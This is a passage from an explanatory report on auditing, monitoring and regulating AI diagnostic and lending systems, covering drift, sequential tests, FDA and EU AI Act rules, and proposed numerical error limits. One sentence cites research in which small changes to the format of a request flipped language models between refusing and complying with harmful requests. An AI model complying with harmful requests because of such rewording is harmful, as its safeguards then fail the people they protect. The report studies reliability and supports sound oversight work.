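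The program also performed well in India over several years. In *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (2025), Brant and colleagues report on a sample of 4,537 of the more than 600,000 people the program had screened at 45 sites. Compared with specialists' regrading of the photographs, the program had a sensitivity of about 97% and a specificity of about 96% for the most severe stages. These figures aren't comparable with the 87% from the IDx-DR trial, which also included milder stages that are harder to detect.

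### Lending models in the pandemic

The pandemic caused a population shift that tests on 2019 data could not have revealed. In a 2020 Bank of England survey, about a third of banks said the pandemic had made their machine-learning models perform worse. This evidence is weak because the banks reported impressions and rarely publish their back-tests.

US unemployment reached almost 15% in April 2020, but the share of credit card debt that was overdue fell from about 2.7% early that year to about 1.6% in the third quarter of 2021. Government payments and payment holidays had kept many borrowers from falling behind. A lending model that had learned from earlier recessions to predict more defaults when unemployment rises would have predicted far too many.

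The reference standard changed too. A US law of March 2020 required lenders to keep reporting borrowers on agreed payment holidays as up to date if they had been up to date before. Some people who would previously have counted as overdue no longer did, so a lender comparing 2020 with 2019 had to separate changes in how borrowers behaved from changes in how they were recorded.

### What recalls can show

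*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices the FDA had authorised by November 2024 and linked 60 of them to 182 recalls. Errors in diagnosis or measurement were the most common cause. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Populations usually change little in a year, so many of these faults were probably present at launch.

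A recall happens only if somebody notices a fault and the company acts on it. If a program starts missing 18% of cases instead of 13%, it shows no sign of malfunction, and the patients it misses go home believing they are healthy. The 94% of devices without a recall therefore include good devices and devices nobody has checked.

### Auditing a random sample

A hospital or manufacturer can check for such a decline with a weekly audit. It draws a random sample of the cases the system has handled, has specialists determine the correct answers without seeing the system's, and counts the system's errors.

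Suppose a system's error rate was 5% at approval and the auditor wants to notice if it rises to 8%. For an 80% chance of noticing and a 5% chance of a false alarm, the sample-size formula from the earlier sections gives

n ≈ [(1.645√(0.05 × 0.95) + 0.842√(0.08 × 0.92))/0.03]² = 383.

With 400 cases, the auditor should raise an alarm if there are 28 or more errors. The exact probability of an alarm is 4.8% if the error rate is still 5%, and 79% if it has risen to 8%.

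An alarm doesn't prove that anything has changed since approval. A test that found 50 errors in 1,000 cases certifies only that the error rate is at most 6.3%. If the true rate had been 6% all along, an audit of 400 cases would raise the alarm about 23% of the time. An auditor who gets an alarm soon after launch should therefore also regrade some of the original test cases and run the approved version on new cases from the original sites. If the error rate is high there too, the first test underestimated it, either by chance or because the test was flawed. If the rate is high only at the new sites, a difference in population is the more likely explanation.

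Detecting a rise in the miss rate takes more work, because only patients who have the disease can be missed. If 5% of patients have it, finding 400 of them requires examining about 8,000 randomly chosen patients. A single clinic may take years to see that many.

A manufacturer can pool audits from all its customers, but pooling can hide a failure at one of them. If one of twenty equally busy clinics installs a faulty camera and its error rate rises from 5% to 25%, the pooled rate rises only to 6%. By the same formula, detecting this increase in the pooled rate takes about 3,100 cases. The manufacturer should therefore also check each clinic's results separately, with a stricter threshold to allow for the number of clinics.

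### Tests that allow constant checking

An auditor who repeats the 400-case test every month has about a 45% chance of at least one false alarm in a year, even if the error rate never changes. Repeatedly testing a growing sample also raises the chance of a false alarm, to about 19% if an analyst runs an ordinary two-sided 5% test after each of ten equal batches.

A sequential test avoids this. The auditor starts with a score of 1 and multiplies it by 0.08/0.05 = 1.6 for every error and by 0.92/0.95 = 0.968 for every correct answer. Errors are more likely if the rate is 8%, so they raise the score. If the rate is still 5%, the average multiplier is

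0.05 × (0.08/0.05) + 0.95 × (0.92/0.95) = 0.08 + 0.92 = 1.

The score then behaves like a gambler's money in a fair game. A gambler who starts with $1 and can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, however long the game lasts. This result is called Ville's inequality. An auditor who raises the alarm when the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever giving a false alarm, even when checking after every case for ten years. If the rate is 8% from the start, the alarm comes after about 390 cases on average.

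The test is slow to detect a rise in the error rate if the system has performed well for a long time. After 2,000 cases at an error rate of 5%, the score is typically around one millionth. If the rate then rises to 8%, the test takes about another 2,100 cases to raise an alarm.

A control chart called CUSUM (for "cumulative sum") fixes this by resetting the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but false alarms will eventually occur. With the alarm set at a score of 64, they occur about once every 10,000 audited cases, or roughly every two years at 400 cases a month. On average, the chart detects a rise to 8% after about 410 cases and a jump to 20% after about 60. CUSUM is usually the better choice for routine monitoring because the error rate is more likely to change during use than on the first day.

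These calculations treat the audited cases as independent. If errors come in clusters, for example because one nurse takes all the blurred photographs, false alarms will be more common.

### Alarms based on inputs alone

Specialist labels are expensive, so many monitoring programs track only the system's inputs and outputs, such as patients' ages, the brightness of photographs, missing values, or the shares of cases that the system flags and rejects. Alarms based on these measurements are fast, cheap, and good at catching broken data feeds. If a hospital's laboratory starts reporting a test in different units, the change will appear in the inputs within hours.

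But an input alarm does not go off if the relation between inputs and true answers changes while the inputs stay the same (see the section on population shift).

An input alarm can also go off when nothing important has happened. In a service that sees 100,000 patients a month, suppose the average age rises from 60.0 to 60.2, with a standard deviation of 15 years. That rise is about three standard errors, so it is statistically significant, but it would hardly affect a diagnosis. An input alarm is most useful as a reason to audit more cases.

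### Labels that arrive late or only for flagged cases

A lender that wants to know which borrowers will default within two years can track missed payments in the first three months instead of waiting. But the link between early missed payments and later default can change. In 2020, payment holidays removed many of the early signs.

Patients whom the screening program flags go on to a specialist, so the clinic learns which alerts were right. Patients whom it clears usually go home without further tests. Suppose the eye program's sensitivity drops from 87% to 70% at a clinic where 24% of patients have the disease, while its specificity stays at 91%. For every 10,000 patients, missed cases rise from 312 to 720. But the share of correct alerts falls only from 75% to 71%, which is easy to overlook or put down to chance. To estimate how many cases the program misses, the clinic has to send some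 randomly chosen cleared patients to the specialist too, just as a bank has to investigate some payments below its alert threshold.

### When treatment changes the record

At the four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff saw the second version's alerts and could act on them, which can distort the results in two opposite ways. If a doctor treats the infection before it damages any organs, a correct alert counts as a false alarm. An alert can also help a patient meet the study's definition of sepsis. That definition requires a suspected infection, which the researchers inferred from a culture order and doses of antibiotics, and an alert can prompt a doctor to order both. Recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four sites, so either both effects were small or they roughly cancelled out.

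The effect can mislead a monitor. In the earlier example of a program that flags patients likely to deteriorate, successful treatment cuts the share of alerts recorded as correct from 40% to 10%. A control chart would signal a problem, and a developer who retrained the model on those records would teach it to rate such patients as low risk.

One remedy is to withhold a random share of alerts. Suppose a hospital hides 200 of 2,000 alerts, and 80 of those 200 patients deteriorate, compared with 180 of the other 1,800. Then 40% of the hidden warnings were correct, and the difference between that and the 10% rate among the other patients measures the benefit of acting on alerts. However, about 60 of the 200 patients deteriorated who would not have if staff had seen their alerts. Few hospitals would accept that once they believed the alerts worked.

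Patients lose nothing when the system runs silently before launch, because everyone still gets the usual care. Even then, the scores may rely on what clinicians already suspect. To test this, Dutta and colleagues repeated their analysis with only the scores from before the first order for a lactate test, which doctors often use to check for sepsis. The AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75. Average precision, the share of correct alerts averaged over all thresholds, rose from 24% to 38%, so the remaining patients were probably sicker as a group and harder to tell apart. In a similar check at four sites, Wong and colleagues found that the AUC fell by much less, 0.01 to 0.03.

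### What the FDA asks for

In its January 2025 draft, the FDA recommends that manufacturers have a plan for monitoring performance after sale. The plan should describe how the manufacturer will collect and analyse data, detect changes in performance and look for their causes, such as a different mix of patients, corrupted data or changes in user behaviour. It should also cover how the manufacturer will release corrections and tell users what it has found. The FDA notes that users may be slow to notice a decline if the process is highly automated, or if the device makes a long-term prediction and another clinician sees the patient later.

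Whether a company has to submit a monitoring plan depends on the route to market. For a 510(k), the FDA generally doesn't require one unless the rules for that type of device do. In a De Novo decision, it can make monitoring a condition for every device in the new category. For the highest-risk devices, it can make the plan a condition of approval. Any company may also submit a plan voluntarily to support its case. The law separately requires manufacturers to report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions.

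The section on monitoring sets no minimum number of audited cases and no error rate that should trigger action. It also doesn't require fresh labels, so a company could submit a plan to monitor mostly inputs. The draft has also moved slowly. Its completion was on the FDA's lower-priority "B-list" a year before the agency made it a top priority.

The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (September 2025) acknowledges that developers test many AI devices mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict performance in changing conditions. The agency asked which measures and data sources people use, what prompts them to investigate further, and how they define a decline in performance. It was particularly interested in methods already working at scale in clinics. In *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, Yoo and Bailey, who write for a law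 firm, say the agency may in future require monitoring plans in submissions.

The FDA received more than 100 comments, and MedTech Dive describes sharp disagreement over who should do the monitoring. AdvaMed, an industry group, opposed new requirements and said existing quality rules were enough. The American Hospital Association wanted the FDA to make manufacturers responsible, because some hospitals, especially rural ones, lack the staff. Patients asked for more openness, including notice when a model changes.

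Another industry group, the Medical Device Manufacturers Association, argued that locked models may not need monitoring because they don't change by themselves. This argument is poor when applied to diagnostic programs. Locking a model keeps f the same, but the error rate also depends on the patients and cameras, which can still change.

### Less evidence before sale in return for more afterwards

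The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper proposes accepting more uncertainty about a generative device before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. The value of this trade depends on what the monitoring consists of. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists three possible kinds of monitoring. The company could periodically rerun the original benchmarks, have clinicians review a sample of real conversations, or watch for drift in the inputs, the data environment or the underlying model.

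Rerunning benchmarks can catch a change in the system, such as when an outside company replaces the language model, but it can't detect a change in the patients. Monitoring the inputs has the limits described above. Only the clinicians' review estimates how often the system fails in real use, so a company that offers only the other two does little to justify a weaker test before sale.

The best argument for the trade is that nobody can sample real conversations with a chat system until people use it. A test of 1,000 prepared conversations with a 5% failure rate puts an upper limit of 6.3% on the true rate, but only for conversations like those in the test. If clinicians review 100 random real conversations a week and find the same rate, the limit after a year is 5.5%, and it applies to the patients who actually use the device. Innolitics adds that large studies before sale can bankrupt a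 small company before it earns anything, and that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. Delay can also harm patients if the device is better than their current care.

The main argument against relying on monitoring after approval is that patients bear the risk while the evidence comes in. Suppose a device handles 10,000 conversations a week and fails in 8% of them instead of the expected 5%. At 100 reviews a week, it takes about four weeks to collect the 400 cases needed to detect the increase. By then the device has handled 40,000 conversations, with about 1,200 more failures than expected. The company also pays for the monitoring and loses sales if it finds a problem. The history of Epic's first sepsis model suggests that a product can stay in use long after researchers have published poor results for it.

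The FDA may also lack the power to enforce such a bargain. The FDA states that the paper doesn't address whether its ideas fit within existing law, and Lenz thinks the monitoring proposals may need new legal authority. Lenz explains that under current quality rules, a design change triggers new testing after release, but a generative device's performance can drift without one.

A gradual release would keep much of the benefit at lower risk. If the FDA limited the device in the example to 1,000 conversations a week until it passed its first audit, there would be about 120 extra failures instead of 1,200 for the same 400 reviews. For this to work, the agency would have to set the number of reviews, the failure rate that triggers action and the action itself before the device goes on sale. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) wants controls after sale to be proportionate to risk, which is compatible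 with a gradual release for the riskier functions and a lighter check for the rest.

### Testing at each hospital before use

Mass General Brigham's trial of the second sepsis model is a good example of local testing. The group trained the model on about 250,000 of its own visits from early 2023, then ran it silently on 198,494 visits between March and August 2024 before deciding whether to use it. At one possible threshold, the model caught 82% of sepsis cases, and staff would have had to assess almost nine patients for each case caught. Dutta and colleagues found no decline in performance over the period, although less than six months is a short time to look for one.

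The local test also showed how much the results depend on the reference standard. For the same model and patients, the AUC was 0.85 under the definition used for US public health surveillance, 0.89 under the one common in research, and 0.94 under a version of the one used for hospital quality reports. A hospital that compared two vendors' published figures without checking the definitions could choose the worse product.

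When each hospital retrains a model, each runs a different system, so a local test is close to essential. Even the threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases differed between hospitals. It was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would have missed many more cases with Emory's threshold.

Even a small local test can be worthwhile. In the earlier example, a program's error rate averages 10%, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points between sites. That average, even if the vendor knows it exactly, is typically off by 4 points as an estimate for one hospital. The hospital can do equally well by labelling 56 of its own cases, since √(0.1 × 0.9/56) is also 4 points. Combining the two estimates reduces the typical estimation error to about 2.8 points.

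Certifying a low miss rate takes far more cases. The two smallest hospitals in the Mass General Brigham study together recorded only 102 sepsis cases in more than five months. If the model had caught 84 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from about 74% to 89%. Small hospitals could pool their results with similar ones, or ask the vendor to pay for the labelling. Hospitals should set the pass mark before testing and allow for the chance that a good system fails. If 100 hospitals each run a test that a good system passes 80% of the time, about 20 of them will reject it.

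## Should the law set a numerical limit on error?

The FDA sets performance goals one device at a time, and the US guidance for banks gives no error limit. The EU's AI Act applies the same accuracy rule to medical and lending systems but doesn't specify a number. Some researchers argue that public authorities should set a numerical limit.

### What the AI Act requires

The Act's strictest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's official overview, *AI Act*, gives credit scoring and AI in robot-assisted surgery as examples. Medical software generally counts as high-risk if an independent body must review it before sale, as it must for most diagnostic programs.

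The Act's *Article 15*, reproduced by the European Commission, requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy" and perform consistently throughout its life. The provider must declare the level of accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The Commission's *Recital 74*, an explanatory passage, ties the appropriate level to the system's purpose and the state of the art.

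Article 15 doesn't specify a metric or require a confidence limit. If 5% of a bank's borrowers default, the provider of a model that flags nobody could truthfully declare an accuracy of 95%. Someone would then have to judge whether that level of accuracy is appropriate. *Article 15*, a guide to the provision from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists the suitability of accuracy thresholds among the points that need to be assessed in context rather than with a yes-or-no check.

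The accuracy duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start date for credit scoring from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and the date for medical devices to 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. Many older systems will also be exempt. For example, the duty won't apply to a scoring system that a bank starts using in November 2027 if its design never changes significantly. The reach of this exemption will depend largely on whether retraining counts as a significant change. For medical devices, the Commission can limit the duty where device law already gives equal protection, and it has until 2 August 2027 to specify those cases.

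One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. A harmonised standard translates a legal requirement into specifications. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider follows one that the EU has formally listed, authorities must presume that the system complies unless they can show otherwise. In May 2023, the Commission asked two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, for harmonised standards on accuracy and other subjects. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, they missed deadlines in April and August 2025. CEN and CENELEC (2025) then adopted what they called an exceptional and temporary measure to speed up the work. By October 2026 they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

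The accuracy standard is at an early stage. Accuracy and robustness first shared one part of a planned standard, on which work began in May 2025, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project listing from the German standards body. Accuracy now has its own part, which DIN lists as starting on 4 August 2026. The draft covers terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance, and is not specific to any sector, according to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*. Because it has to cover uses as different as exam marking and tumour detection, it is unlikely to set a maximum error rate for either.

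### A proposal to fix the number first

In April 2026, Natan Levy and Gadi Perl of the Hebrew University of Jerusalem argued in *Bounding the Black Box* that regulators should set the error limit before anyone tests the system. Their argument has four steps.

1. Laws require AI systems to pose no more than an acceptable risk, but they don't express that risk as a number or provide a way to check it.
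2. Statistical tests can put an upper limit on how often a system fails, without access to its internal workings.
3. How much failure is acceptable is a value judgement, which engineers can't derive from the system.
4. A public authority should therefore fix a maximum failure probability and a range of inputs, and certify a system only if a test shows that it stays within the limit over that range.

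The first step is largely right about Article 15. But another example, the risk framework from the US standards agency NIST, is voluntary. Outside general AI laws, there are numerical limits such as the eye program's performance goals and the Basel Committee's thresholds for trading models.

The third step is convincing. Levy and Perl compare the permitted failure rate to a speed limit, which reflects how many accidents a society will tolerate in return for mobility. The comparison also suggests that one number is not enough, since countries set different limits for motorways and streets near schools.

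As earlier sections explained, the second step holds for a random sample of cases with known answers, but Levy and Perl propose two other tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which measure something else.

### What RoMA and gRoMA measure

RoMA (Robustness Measurement and Assessment) starts from a single input, such as a photograph of a diseased eye that a program has correctly flagged.

1. The tester makes many randomly altered copies of the photograph, none of which differs from the original by more than a set amount, ε.
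2. The program scores each copy, and the tester records the highest confidence it gives to any wrong answer.
3. The tester checks whether these scores follow a bell curve and, if they don't, applies a mathematical transformation to make them fit.
4. The tester uses the curve to calculate the probability that a random alteration would push the wrong answer's score above a threshold.

To use gRoMA, the tester repeats this for a random set of correctly classified inputs from one category, averages the results and adds a margin for sampling error, calculated with Hoeffding's inequality. According to *gRoMA* (2023), which introduced the tool, the guarantee depends on the inputs being representative.

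The method in *RoMA* doesn't formally guarantee how often a model will make errors after deployment, although Levy and Katz (2021) say it does. Suppose a program examines 1,000 people with an eye disease, flags 870 and misses 130. The tester alters the photographs of the 870 and finds that, on average, 0.1% of the alterations make the program miss the disease. With the 95% Hoeffding margin for 870 photographs, the certified failure rate is at most about 4%. The program misses 13% of the patients, but the certified rate doesn't reflect this because the test excluded the 130 people it missed.

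The same problem arises in lending. A model that approves every applicant gives the same answer after any small change to an application. Its failure rate is zero among borrowers who repay, although it misses every defaulter.

If a program misses a share m of patients on their original photographs, and alterations cause it to miss a share q of those it had caught, then

miss rate on altered photographs ≤ m + (1 − m)q.

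In the example, this is 13% + 87% × 0.1%, or 13.1%. Nearly all of it comes from m, which the tester can learn only from patients whose true condition is known. A perturbation test is still a useful addition, especially for chat systems. Levy and Perl cite research in which small changes to the format of a request made leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5% to 20% of the time.

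### The bell curve assumption

RoMA can report very small probabilities from few samples because it assumes that the scores follow a bell curve. Suppose the wrong-answer scores average 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the program fails if a score exceeds 0.50. That threshold is six standard deviations above the average, so the bell curve gives a failure probability of about one in a billion, even if the tester made only 1,000 altered copies and saw no failures.

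If one alteration in a million, perhaps glare at a particular angle, makes the program fail outright, there is a 99.9% chance that none of the 1,000 copies includes it. The scores would still look like a bell curve, but the true failure rate would be about a thousand times the reported one. Levy and Perl acknowledge that sampling can miss a narrow but catastrophic weakness, so an unsafe system can pass certification.

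RoMA has done well in tests at ordinary failure rates. On aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, small enough for an exact calculation, its estimates were within 1% of the true values and took under 16 minutes instead of hours. With random typing errors in text, the scores often failed the check for a bell curve, yet two estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the exact figures. This is accurate enough to check a limit of 5%, but not to confirm a rate of one in a billion.

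Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee fails when the scores don't fit a bell curve. They suggest either exact counting, which is too slow for large networks, or "domain narrowing", certifying only a range of inputs where the scores do fit. For a language model, the tester might replace words with synonyms instead of adding typing errors, but the certificate then wouldn't cover the typing errors patients make.

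Levy and Perl also say that industry has not adopted these academic tools, and that if ε were badly chosen, the certificate would show compliance with a flawed measure. The certificate doesn't cover fairness, deliberate attacks or inputs outside the agreed range.

Most of these problems come from the tools. A regulator could replace them with an auditor's test on a random sample of labelled cases and keep the rest of the proposal.

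### Why testing alone cannot show one failure in a billion

Levy and Perl's worked example is a car's automatic emergency brake. They borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion) per hour of operation. They describe how the test would work but report no measured failure rate. They say Hoeffding's inequality gives the sample size needed for 99% confidence, but they don't state the number. The inequality requires about 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images to certify a rate of one failure in a billion images, even if the system makes no errors. At a million images a second, the test would take about 73,000 years.

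The exact method would need only about 4.6 billion error-free images, but that is still for a limit per image rather than per hour. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so a limit of one failure in a billion hours is equivalent to one in 36 trillion images.

In 1993, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli explained the general problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, which means it fails on average once in ten billion hours. The table shows how long a tester would expect to wait for the first failure.

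| Copies running at once | Expected wait |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

A tester can certify a failure rate without seeing a failure, but this also takes too long. By the rule of three, certifying at most 10⁻⁹ failures per hour with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 34 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

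Fixing faults and extrapolating the improvement doesn't help enough either. In one experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing successive bugs reduced a program's failure rate from 98% of inputs to 0.08%. If that trend continued, the programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Butler and Finelli identified one exception, a system that receives inputs rarely but can be tested quickly. If it handles one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected test time falls to 1.3 years. Many medical and lending systems are like this, since a computer can process a stored photograph or loan application in moments. But as Butler and Finelli note, the tester also has to check whether each answer is correct. Certifying an error rate of one in a billion patients would require three billion patients with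 known diagnoses, more than a third of the world's population.

Later researchers reached similar conclusions. Bishop, in *Does Software have to be Ultra Reliable in Safety Critical Systems?*, writes that the upper limits testing can place on failure rates are too high for critical systems such as avionics. Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, concludes that only relatively modest claims of reliability can be scientifically justified.

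### What else could support such a claim

Aviation has a numerical target, but its regulators don't verify it by measuring the software's failure rate. Developers follow a standard, DO-178, that requires them to trace every requirement through design, code and tests. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the current version gives no guidance on predicting reliability from data about how the software was developed, because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) pointed out in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that even for the most critical software, developers do not usually demonstrate rigorously that it meets its target. Aviation is therefore a precedent for fixing a number publicly, but not for certifying software against it by sampling.

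A very low failure rate therefore needs other kinds of evidence. One option is to put a simple safeguard between the model and the patient. If a language model proposes drug doses, a short conventional program can block any dose above a fixed maximum, and engineers may be able to prove that it does so for every possible input. The claim that the system never exceeds that maximum then depends on the short program and not on the model. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) is about how to assess whether software is free of faults. Freedom from faults is a realistic aim for a short safeguard, but not for a diagnostic model known to miss 13% of cases.

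Another option is a second check by a person or a separate system. Suppose the model proposes a dangerous dose in at most one prescription in 1,000, and a pharmacist overlooks one dangerous dose in 100. If their mistakes are unrelated, a dangerous dose reaches a patient at most once in 100,000 prescriptions. But if the model's mistakes are the kind that pharmacists find plausible, the rate could be as high as one in 1,000. Showing the lower rate directly would take about 300,000 error-free prescriptions. Butler and Finelli make the same objection to using several independently written programs, because no feasible experiment can show that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

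Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, warns that expensive analyses in support of very low accident rates "are so often wrong". A regulator should therefore treat a claimed rate of one in a billion as a judgement about the design, even if it comes with a calculation.

Most diagnostic and lending systems make errors far more often than this, and testing a limit of 5% takes hundreds of labelled cases instead of billions. For these systems, deciding what the limit should be is harder than testing whether a system meets it.

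### The case against a single number

A single limit on the error rate treats all errors as equally bad. The table compares three invented programs on 10,000 patients, of whom 500 have a disease. In the last row, a missed case counts as 20 times as harmful as a false alarm.

| | Program A | Program B | Program that flags nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cases | 50 | 400 | 500 |
| False alarms | 450 | 100 | 0 |
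| Error rate | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Total harm | 1,450 | 8,100 | 10,000 |

All three have the same error rate, but Program A does much less harm than the others. A regulator can deal with this by limiting missed cases and false alarms separately. It still has to weigh one against the other, which is particularly difficult in lending. The bank loses money when it misses a defaulter, while a false alarm denies a reliable applicant a loan. If the bank sets the limits, it has little reason to give the applicant's loss much weight.

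A fixed limit can also keep out a system that is better than existing care. Suppose that, of 1,000 people with an eye disease, half see a specialist who catches 73% of cases, so 365 people get a diagnosis. A program in primary care would reach 900 of them and catch 87%, or 783. A law that capped missed cases at 5% would ban the program and leave 418 more people undiagnosed. Conversely, where specialists see everyone and miss only 3%, a limit of 15% would admit a program much worse than current care.

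A regulator could instead require each system to be at least as good as current care. That would be fairer to patients in the first example, but the regulator would need to know how good current care is, and often nobody has measured it. The standard would also be low wherever care is poor. A sensible compromise is to compare the system with current care and set an absolute limit, which the regulator can relax if the alternative is no care at all.

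A limit also gives developers a reason to avoid difficult cases. In an earlier example, a system was wrong on 3% of patients without cataracts and 23% of those with them, or 5% overall. If the law required an error rate below 4%, the developer could comply by excluding cataract patients from the intended population or by programming the system to decline to answer for them. Neither change would improve the system. Excluding these patients might still be right, because a 23% error rate may be too high to rely on, but they would then need another service. A regulator can discourage unnecessary exclusions by specifying which patients the system must cover and the share of cases it must answer.

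### Limits set for each use

These objections apply most strongly to a single limit for all high-risk systems. Levy and Perl instead want public deliberation on acceptable failure rates for different categories of system. This fits Recital 74, which ties the appropriate level of accuracy to a system's intended purpose.

A separate limit for each use would have clear advantages over the present arrangements. A company would know the standard before it paid for a trial, and patients or borrowers could challenge a limit they thought too loose. Regulators would also find it harder to lower the standard for a product that had just failed. A published limit for retinal software would have avoided the confusion over which goals the eye program had to beat.

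Setting a separate limit for each use also has drawbacks. Regulators would have to set hundreds of limits, often with little evidence about new kinds of product. A limit that suits the first product may be too lenient once better ones arrive, so each limit would need a review date. Under a strict cut-off, one system can also pass and another fail when their error rates are nearly equal. The Basel test reduces this problem by raising a bank's capital requirement in steps, and a device regulator could similarly require closer monitoring of systems that only just pass.

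Levy and Perl suggest that international standards bodies turn the agreed limits into technical standards. These bodies have the expertise, but the choice of how many missed tumours or wrongly refused loans to accept should be made in public. In November 2026 the EU's ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to be more open about how the AI standards are developed (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

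On balance, the law should require a published limit for each high-risk use but leave the value to the regulator for that field. The regulator should set separate limits for missed cases and false alarms, and state the population, the confidence level and how to count cases the system declines. Article 15 already makes providers declare their accuracy, so the EU could start by requiring each declaration to include these details. Buyers could then compare products, and regulators would have better evidence for setting the limits.
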